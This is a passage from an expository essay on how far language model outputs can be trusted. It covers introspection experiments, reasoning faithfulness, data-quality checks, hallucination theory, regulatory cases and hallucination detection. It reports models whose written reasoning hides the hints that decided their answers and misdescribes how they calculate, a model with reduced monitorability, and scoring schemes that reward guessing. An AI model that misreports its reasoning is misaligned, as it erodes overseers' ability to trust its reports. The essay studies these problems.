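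A patient's "I am in pain" is evidence of pain because people say it more often when they are hurt, and tend to stop when a painkiller works. A model's report would need to depend similarly on the state it describes. Lindsey sets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training included that fact meets only the first condition. The state must also influence the report internally, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, instead of just turning an impulse to say "love" into the word "love". Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

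Removing every description of experience from the training text would rule out imitation, but the model would then also lack the word "pain". A report that met all four conditions would still be evidence only of an internal state. Getting from that state to experience would take a further argument, which Lindsey doesn't attempt.

### Injected concepts

Researchers can't check a model's report of pain against a pain they know it has, so Lindsey put a known state into a model. He recorded the model's activations, its internal numbers, just before it replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for "bread". He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

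An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected concept before mentioning it, and named the right concept. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general drift towards "yes" can't explain the result.

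In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into a model, and it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The denial is false, but anyone who reads the full reply can guess what Lindsey had injected.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) adapted it to six models that accept images and found that only Gemma-3-27B named concepts reliably.

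| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False reports without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% or more | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |

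The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts and scoring differ. The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer in each column and exclude incoherent answers.

Gemma's figures show how much the value of a report depends on background data. If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, a "yes" makes an injection about 99 per cent probable. If someone tampers with only one conversation in 1,000 and the same rates hold, the probability of tampering after a "yes" is only about 13 per cent, because most "yes" reports are then false alarms.

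Models were generally better at noticing an injection than at naming it. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen only to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97 per cent. A wrong guess of "apple" is therefore much better evidence of Qwen's habits than of what they injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. At one setting, injection also led Qwen to claim, in 29 per cent of its answers, that it felt as though it had hands. It said "yes" more often than that when asked about injected thoughts, but at many layers it said "yes" just as often when asked about injections into a different model.

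Small changes to the task can also make the reports useless. Gemma's 34.7 per cent came from trials with a blank grey image. The rate fell to 2.7 per cent when the image showed an unrelated object, and to zero when the question about the injection came before the question about what was visible. With another wording, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93 per cent of pictures although nobody had injected anything. For a picture of an apple, it named "temptation", which was false as a report about the experiment but a fair indication of what was in the picture and of what people associate with apples.

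### What a yes or a no depends on

A model's "no" can also mislead. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier exchange, then stopped the injection before asking the model about them. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. Measurements inside the model showed a strong "yes" signal that faded in the last few layers.

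They also measured how much the model's layers revealed about which of nine concepts had been injected. The measure averages Scarantino's over all the cases, and its maximum here was 3.17 bits. The document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. But in Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered the accuracy of detection from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, so a prompt that draws accurate reports from one model may reduce accuracy in another.

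Training explains some of the missed injections and some of the false reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study partly by Anthropic researchers, tested Gemma 3 27B before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This version reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one, so its reports carried almost no information about whether an injection had occurred. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, false reports fell to about zero after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The study also found that refusal behaviour learned in training suppresses correct reports. A developer's choices about how an assistant should behave can therefore change what it reports about itself.

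Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect injections as such. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection are unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these as injections too. When the models could also choose "input intervention", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". A "yes" from either model is therefore evidence that something unusual happened, but much weaker evidence that anyone altered its activations. The criticism may not apply to Claude, but outsiders can't test this because they can't alter its activations.

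Singh and colleagues found a related problem in an earlier experiment, in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input words did as well or better, so the models could have succeeded by using the input text, without any access to their own states.

They also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states, and that accurate reports can't establish that it does. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and be right every time without monitoring itself in any richer sense. This is a good reason to hesitate over the word "introspection", but it doesn't make the report any worse as evidence, just as a thermometer's lack of self-knowledge doesn't make its reading worse evidence of the temperature.

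### Does written reasoning report what produced the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers tend to treat this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate. In earlier Anthropic research, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two internal paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which was not what it had done. Its explanation was still good evidence of how people write about addition.

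Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to be part of the process that produced it than an explanation written afterwards, because each token becomes input for the tokens after it. But the reasoning can still leave out something that changed the answer. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

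In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models' answers shifted towards A, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 Anthropic study using prompts containing hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39 per cent.

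At such rates, the absence of a hint from a model's reasoning is only weak evidence that no hint decided the answer. Suppose hints decide half of a model's answers, and its reasoning mentions the hint in a quarter of those cases and never in the others. If the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the probability that one decided the answer falls only from 50 to 43 per cent. The tests may exaggerate the problem for harder tasks, though. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the intermediate steps. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reduced monitorability, meaning its reasoning gives people less help in working out what the model is doing.

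A doctor might type "I suspect high potassium" above a patient's chart, and the model might write a careful paragraph about the reading of 6.1 before calling it dangerous. We can't tell from the paragraph whether the doctor's remark influenced that conclusion, but we could test this by deleting the remark and running the same chart several more times.

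## Why are checks on data not enough for generated statements?

A hospital can use well-established checks to decide whether to rely on its potassium records. Each check compares the data with something else, such as a second copy, a rule or an original document. A generated sentence often has nothing like this to be compared with, so some of the checks can't run and others pass whether the sentence is true or false.

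### What the checks compare

ISO/IEC 25012, an international standard from 2008, lists fifteen characteristics of data quality, including accuracy, completeness and portability. It distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. A value is syntactically accurate if it is one of the permitted values, and semantically accurate if it is also the right one. In a column of test names, the misspelled "Potasium" is syntactically inaccurate, while "Sodium" beside a potassium result is a permitted value but semantically inaccurate.

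*Data Safety Guidance* (2026), by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, lists 24 properties of data whose loss can make a system dangerous. They include timeliness, traceability and fidelity, which is how well the data match the real thing they describe. Whether data have lost a property depends on how they are used. The guidance defines integrity as requiring data to be "correct, true and unaltered". The false reading of 6.1 would fail that definition, although it has integrity in the narrower sense of being unaltered.

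Engineers test for these properties in several ways. A checksum is a number that the sender computes from the data and sends with them. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. In a simple version, the analyser adds the digits of 6.1 and sends 7 with the reading. If a fault on the line turns the 6 into a 4, the receiver gets 5 and rejects the message. The sum would miss a swap to 1.6, so real checksums use formulas that also depend on the order of the digits. A validation rule compares a value with limits that someone has set, and might reject any potassium reading below 1 or above 10.

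Reconciliation compares two sets of records that should match. In 2020, English health officials lost track of nearly 16,000 positive Covid-19 tests because Excel deleted results without warning when an old file format ran out of rows. SCSC (2025), the previous edition of the guidance, includes this incident. Counting the records at each end of the transfer would have revealed the loss. Staff can also check provenance, the history of where data came from and who changed them, and repeatability, which means that the same query on the same records gives the same answer.

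Checks like these depend on assumptions about how data go wrong. SCSC describes a high-speed link between several safety-critical systems, on which a failed transceiver began to transmit random noise. The receivers used parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks, which are related to the toy checksum, but the designers had expected only occasional errors in real messages. Several apparently valid messages got through every second, which could have killed someone. To illustrate with invented figures, a 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random message passes about once in 65,536 times. If 200,000 random messages arrive every second, about three of them pass. A checksum can show that a message probably matches what someone sent, but in this case there was no original message to match.

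Even an ordinary record may have no separate source to check it against. If a nurse types a patient's answers straight into an electronic form, the form is the source. For such cases, the Edinburgh Clinical Trials Unit's procedure *Data Quality Control (QC) Checks* (2024) suggests comparing fields that hold the same data for different purposes, but notes that a suitable check may not always exist.

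### A sentence without a record

Suppose the model on the ward receives a patient's chart and writes "Potassium has been stable since admission". No field in the database contains that claim. The table shows how each check applies to a stored potassium reading and to the generated sentence.

| Check | Stored "6.1" | "Potassium has been stable since admission" |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Is it what the analyser sent? | Is it what the model wrote? |
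| Validation rule | Is the number within limits? | Is the sentence well formed and short enough? |
| Reconciliation | Does the laboratory's copy match? | Nothing to match until someone defines "stable" |
| Provenance | Which sample, analyser and time? | Which model, prompt and chart? |
| Repeatability | Does the query return 6.1 again? | Does the model write the same words again? |

The hospital can and should run most of these checks on the sentence, because a garbled screen is dangerous whatever the model wrote. But a false sentence can pass every check except reconciliation, and reconciliation now requires judgement. Suppose the potassium readings since admission are 4.0, 4.4 and 5.1. A doctor who takes "stable" to mean "within the normal range" will accept the sentence, because all three readings are normal, but one who takes it to mean "hardly changing" will reject it, because potassium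 has risen by 1.1. If the model had written "Potassium was 5.1", a program could have extracted the number and compared it with the field as before.

Provenance is also weaker evidence for the generated sentence than for the reading in the chart. A log can prove that the chart was in the model's input, but not that the sentence depended on the chart. The model might have written "stable" because summaries of charts often include the word.

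SCSC's working group lists large language models and generative AI among the subjects it still has to develop. The 2024 edition of its guidance excludes most hazards of heavily data-driven systems, because those hazards arise at the level of society, the whole system or the algorithm. This limit is reasonable for guidance on data, but a hospital that follows the guidance will still need other evidence to support the sentences its model generates.

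### Six points of failure

Floridi and colleagues describe six steps where failures can occur between the text people wrote and the claim a reader takes from an output. Tokenisation, building the dataset and training happen before anyone uses the model, while prompting, sampling and interpretation happen each time someone uses it.

Splitting text into tokens can hide something the answer depends on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. Even when every character of the question arrives intact, a model may receive the word as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of eight letters. This makes the task harder but not impossible. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

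Ordinary data checks help most with the dataset, because people can search it for duplicates, corrupted files and known falsehoods. Training then generalises from the dataset, and the result may not fit an unusual case. If most medical text that mentions a potassium of 6.1 then discusses treatment, a model may do the same for a patient whose sample was damaged, even though every document it learned from was correct.

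Checks on the stored characters would miss three kinds of failure. A prompt can be ambiguous, as when two doctors with different patients ask the same question about the latest potassium. Sampling can pick an unlikely token, such as "low" when the recorded value is high. A reader can also misinterpret a correct sentence. If a patient with kidney disease has had a potassium of 5.8 all week, a doctor who reads "stable" as "normal" will not realize that it is high.

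Floridi and colleagues call hallucination intrinsic to the architecture rather than a bug. Kalai and colleagues disagree, because a system that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Floridi and colleagues' own definition counts every refusal as sound, so "intrinsic" can't mean that every possible model hallucinates. The more plausible claim is that a model hallucinates if it answers a wide enough range of questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) similarly treats the problem as a trade-off between avoiding hallucination and answering more questions.

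### False sentences from true training text

Kalai and colleagues prove that removing every error from the training text would not be enough to prevent false outputs from a base model. A base model has been through only the first stage of training, where it learns to predict text.

Their proof compares writing with judging. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of strings in each. A judge receives a string that is equally likely to be a sample of the error-free training text or a random member of E, and has to decide whether it is valid. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into such a judge by accepting every string to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. If err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of strings that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

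err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the training text falls above the threshold and how often the model's own output does.

Twice the judge's error rate is the share of errors it accepts plus the share of training text it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share accepted can't exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. The judge rejects training text with a probability at or below 1/|E|, and the share of such text differs by at most δ from the share of the model's output at or below the same threshold. That output consists of the remaining errors and some valid strings, and the valid strings have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding these up gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges into the bound.

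A version for questions uses the numbers of valid and wrong replies to each question. If someone asks for a birthday in a fixed format, the right date and "I don't know" are valid and the other 364 dates are wrong, so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5 per cent. If the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time and δ is 1 per cent, the model writes a wrong date at least about 18.5 per cent of the time.

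For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound from the training text itself. Let sr be the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. They summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of them wrong. That holds only approximately, and only for very large N. Even with δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 per cent for 100 million examples and less than 8 per cent for one million. The reason for counting facts that appear once comes from Alan Turing, who showed that their share of a sample estimates how much the sample has missed altogether. A model could memorise a birthday it has seen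 once, but it has to guess or abstain on one it has never seen.

The bound assumes that all the training text is valid and that every string is either valid or an error. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which contains mistakes and half-truths, to lead to more errors. The bound is also useful only if δ is small. They argue that it will be, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. Later training can make δ larger. GPT-4's stated probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards, so the bound doesn't apply directly to the chatbot that people use.

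Critics have questioned what the theory counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the theory's 2024 version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no semantic notion of truth and treats as fact any statement that the source of the documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper partly avoids this problem because its set of errors, E, can include all false statements, but someone still has to know which statements are false. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that models can also give wrong answers by repeating common human misconceptions, not just by guessing. Kalai and colleagues accept this and list errors in the training text as a separate cause.

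### Rewarding "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this point, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model with a probability p of being right can expect

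p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above 0.75.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and have an even chance of being right on each of the other 40. One answers all 100, and the other abstains on those 40.

| Behaviour on the 40 uncertain questions | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, with 20 right and 20 wrong | 80 | 20 |
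| Abstains | 60 | 60 |

Developers who choose between the two models by the first score will release the one that makes things up. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the penalty added to mainstream benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive in place. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a related way to encourage abstention without changing the base model.

The rule rewards models for acting on their confidence, but it can't make that confidence justified. With "6.1" in its input, a model would probably be very confident that the patient's potassium was 6.1. If it gave that answer, it would gain a point if the examiner took the answer key from the laboratory's records, but lose 3 if the examiner took it from a second, undamaged sample. A hospital can prepare an answer key for a test, but it won't have one for each new sentence a model generates on the ward.

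### The same answer every time

Engineers value repeatability because a fault is easier to investigate if they can reproduce it. Language models often lack it even at temperature zero, when the program draws nothing at random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

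The cause is rounding. On a computer that keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles several people's requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds up a model's internal numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on other people's requests, and all 1,000 answers were then identical.

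A model can give the same answer every time it is asked where Feynman was born and still be wrong. If it misreads a chart, deterministic software will reproduce the mistake for as long as the model and its input stay the same. Determinism is still useful because an engineer who deletes a doctor's remark from a prompt and sees the answer change can attribute the change to the remark instead of to chance.

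Even with deterministic software, chatbots' answers can vary because of new search results or an update to the model. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks in which its staff asked leading models the same questions every day. They marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The models were accurate on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods around the most sensitive topics. But some gave outdated information as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations. There were few clear failures of consistency, but in one case a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The Open Data Institute (ODI) found high levels of inconsistency in models' answers to its own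 benchmark questions about British public services.

Full Fact scores consistency separately from factuality and timeliness, and the three can conflict. If a benefit rate changes on Monday, a chatbot that repeats Sunday's answer is consistent but wrong. If the rate stays the same and the chatbot gives a wrong answer on Sunday and the right one on Monday, it is inconsistent, but the person who asks on Monday gets the right answer. A change in the answer is therefore a reason to check it, but doesn't show which answer to believe.

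### Correcting a statement that nobody stored

European data protection law has a remedy that works well for records. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. If a hospital has the wrong date of birth for a patient, a clerk changes one field, and every later query returns the right date.

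Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded the privacy group noyb, tried to use this remedy after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for him. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told him that it could not stop ChatGPT from doing this. noyb announced a complaint to the Austrian authority in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), where it also objected that the company couldn't say where the data came from. A date of birth follows no pattern, so Kalai and colleagues would expect base models to get such facts wrong. The false date may never have appeared in any document about Schrems, in which case there is no source to name and no entry to correct.

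A second complaint concerns a much more harmful statement. As the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* recounts, a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, and it produced a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The crime was invented, but the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. On its case page, noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. Deletion removes the record of the story from stored conversations but doesn't prevent the model from composing it again, which is why the complaint also asks for fine-tuning.

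Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the case in 2025 and was still handling it in October 2026. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, October 2026) raises the prior question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. It argues that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On that view, a person's right to correction would depend partly on how readers interpret the statement. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026) argues that regulators shouldn't concentrate on factual precision alone, because a hallucination can also mislead through ambiguity or bias.

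In May 2026, the Canadian privacy commissioners concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial law, partly because ChatGPT produced factual inaccuracies about individuals (Daily Sabah, *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*). They considered the complaint well founded and conditionally resolved. OpenAI's promises in return include a better explanation of how users can challenge the accuracy of an answer (Engadget, *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*). The company will also test whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives, though refusing to give a date prevents a false one from appearing without supplying the correct one.

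In November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority reprimanded a chatbot company under the GDPR for training on users' sensitive data without their explicit consent (*L’APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*). The authority could establish which data the company had used and whether users had agreed, and it didn't have to decide whether anything the chatbot wrote was true.

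A regulator who orders a correction to a model's outputs also has to check whether it worked. With a database, one query is enough. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the false murder story to one answer in 1,000. Someone who asked the question 100 times would still have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. They would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and they would still have tested only one way of asking.

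## How can the meaning and truth of an output be tested?

Hospital staff have no answer key for a sentence that a model has just written, so they have to compare it with the model's other answers to the same question, a second model's reaction to it, or documents. Mathematicians can also run a model's argument through a program that checks proofs. These methods differ a good deal in what they can establish about truth.

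### Semantic entropy

The simplest method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. But a program that compares strings will count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposed semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method and tested it on several models.

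A program computes semantic entropy in three steps. First, it samples several answers to one question (Farquhar and colleagues usually took ten). Second, it groups the answers that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true. A language model judges this given the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about France's capital. Third, the program applies Shannon's entropy formula to the groups.

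Suppose ten samples come out like this:

| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | Paris |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 2 | Paris |
| "Lyon" | 1 | Lyon |

Over the four wordings, the entropy is

−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits

The first three wordings entail each other, so there are only two meanings, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Over those, the entropy is

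−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. If the model had named ten different cities, both figures would have been 3.32 bits.

This version only counts answers. The standard version also uses the probability the model gave each answer, which companies don't always disclose. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

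Grouping answers by meaning can still change the measured entropy a lot with recent models. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) put two diagnosis questions to each model 500 times. With one kind of prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the first question with 11 different strings, an entropy of 2.09 bits. All 11 fell into one clinical category, so the entropy over categories was zero. On the second question, GPT-5.5 with a basic prompt had an entropy of 1.23 bits over strings and 1.13 over categories, so the model was giving different diagnoses, not just different phrasings.

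Whether two answers mean the same thing can depend on what the reader needs. Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. On the ward, it would also separate "Potassium was 6.1" from "Potassium was high", although a doctor deciding whether to repeat the test might treat them as the same answer.

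### Ten identical wrong answers

If the model answers "Lyon" ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that a different random draw would have produced a different answer. It doesn't help with mistakes that a model has learned and repeats. *HalluScan* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding".

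A score of zero can also occur by chance. If a model gives a different answer 5 per cent of the time, ten samples will all miss that answer about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). *SENECA* (2026) tries to correct for this by estimating how much of the distribution the samples missed.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors separately. They took a model's most probable answer and 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same wrong meaning. They scored each detection method by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to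 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

That collapse is largely built into the definition, since an error that never varies can't have a higher entropy than a correct answer. The frequency of such errors is more informative. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models improve, resampling therefore reveals a smaller share of their remaining errors.

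The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make confident errors more common. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five models before and after that training. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Such errors rose from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B and at least tenfold in the other four models. When Huang and colleagues sampled the trained models' confident errors ten more times, 68.4 per cent came back as the same invented name or fact.

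Other researchers have repeated the general test of semantic entropy, with mixed results. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small models on three sets of questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. *BEACON* (2026) combined many signals, of which semantic entropy was the most useful.

| Test | Models | AUROC of semantic entropy |
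|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | six, from 7 to 70 billion parameters | 0.79 on average |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 0.70–0.83 |
| Li and colleagues, question answering | four, from 3 to 14 billion parameters | 0.59–0.66 |
| Li and colleagues, summaries | the same four | 0.52–0.56 |
| *BEACON* | several | 0.60 |
| Huang and colleagues, before assistant training | five, from 7 to 14 billion parameters | 0.78 |
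| Huang and colleagues, after assistant training | the same five | 0.51 |

Different settings explain some of the spread. Li and colleagues took five samples instead of ten. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, where most of the others used 1, and a lower temperature makes answers more alike. Still, a hospital can't assume that the original paper's 0.79 holds for its own model and questions. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that measuring the length of an answer did about as well as semantic entropy. None of these experiments used the largest current models.

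### A second model's opinion

A model may repeat a mistake that other models do not make. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore ran one model's answers through a second model and trained a small classifier on the internal numbers of both. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

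A second model can also help detect errors without any training. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the second model finds each token of the first model's answer. On a well-known multiple-choice exam, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 pairs of models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines disagreement between several models with disagreement among one model's own answers. It reports that, across ten tasks with long answers, the combined measure detected errors better than the single-model measure alone.

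Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have learned from much of the same text and may repeat its mistakes. They can also agree for reasons unrelated to the subject. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a model that chose option A in 81 per cent of its replies to multiple-choice questions, so its answers appeared reliable whenever A was correct. If ten models read the same chart on the ward, they would all report 6.1, but their agreement would not show that the chart matched the patient's blood.

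An option that takes less computation is to use the probabilities that the first model gave to its own tokens. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that these could in principle expose a model that always gives the same wrong answer but assigns it a low probability. This check would also miss the errors that Huang and colleagues counted, because they counted only errors whose tokens the model had given a high probability.

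Engineers who can see a model's internal numbers can also train a classifier on them, using answers that people or programs have already marked. Li and colleagues found that one such classifier, SAPLMA, scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering, well above semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better than a simpler classifier, which got worse when the questions differed from those in its training. Li and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset, which favours the classifiers.

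### Checking one claim at a time

Claim checking tests an answer by comparing it with sources. A program splits the answer into short claims, searches for documents relevant to each one, and judges whether the documents support it. The result is usually the share of claims that the documents support. FActScore, a 2023 test based on biographies, made the approach popular, and later tests replaced its fixed set of Wikipedia articles with web searches.

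Suppose a model writes, "Potassium was 6.1 on Monday and normal on Tuesday, so it needed no treatment." A program might split this into three claims, one about each day and one about treatment. This drops the word "so", and with it the claim that the second reading justified leaving the patient untreated. If the second claim becomes "It was normal on Tuesday", the reference to potassium is also lost, and the next step may count a normal heart tracing as support.

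A search for supporting documents can miss one that exists, which makes a true claim look unsupported. Negative claims are especially hard to check. Confirming that a patient had no treatment requires the whole chart, while a single note can confirm that the patient had some. A web search can also return a page that repeats the model's mistake, particularly when both draw on the same misconception.

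Another language model usually does the third step, and it makes mistakes too. If 100 of the 1,000 claims in a set of answers lack support, a judge model that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900 will flag 135 claims in total. A third of its flags are wrong, it misses ten unsupported claims, and the share of unsupported claims appears to be 13.5 per cent instead of 10. People can estimate the judge's error rates by checking a sample of claims themselves, and then correct the total.

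Li and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* both used GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were right, so its errors affect their AUROC figures. *The Illusion of Progress* compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with those of three human annotators on 200 answers, chosen to include many where GPT-4o-mini and an older word-matching score disagreed. Agreement with the humans was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for word matching.

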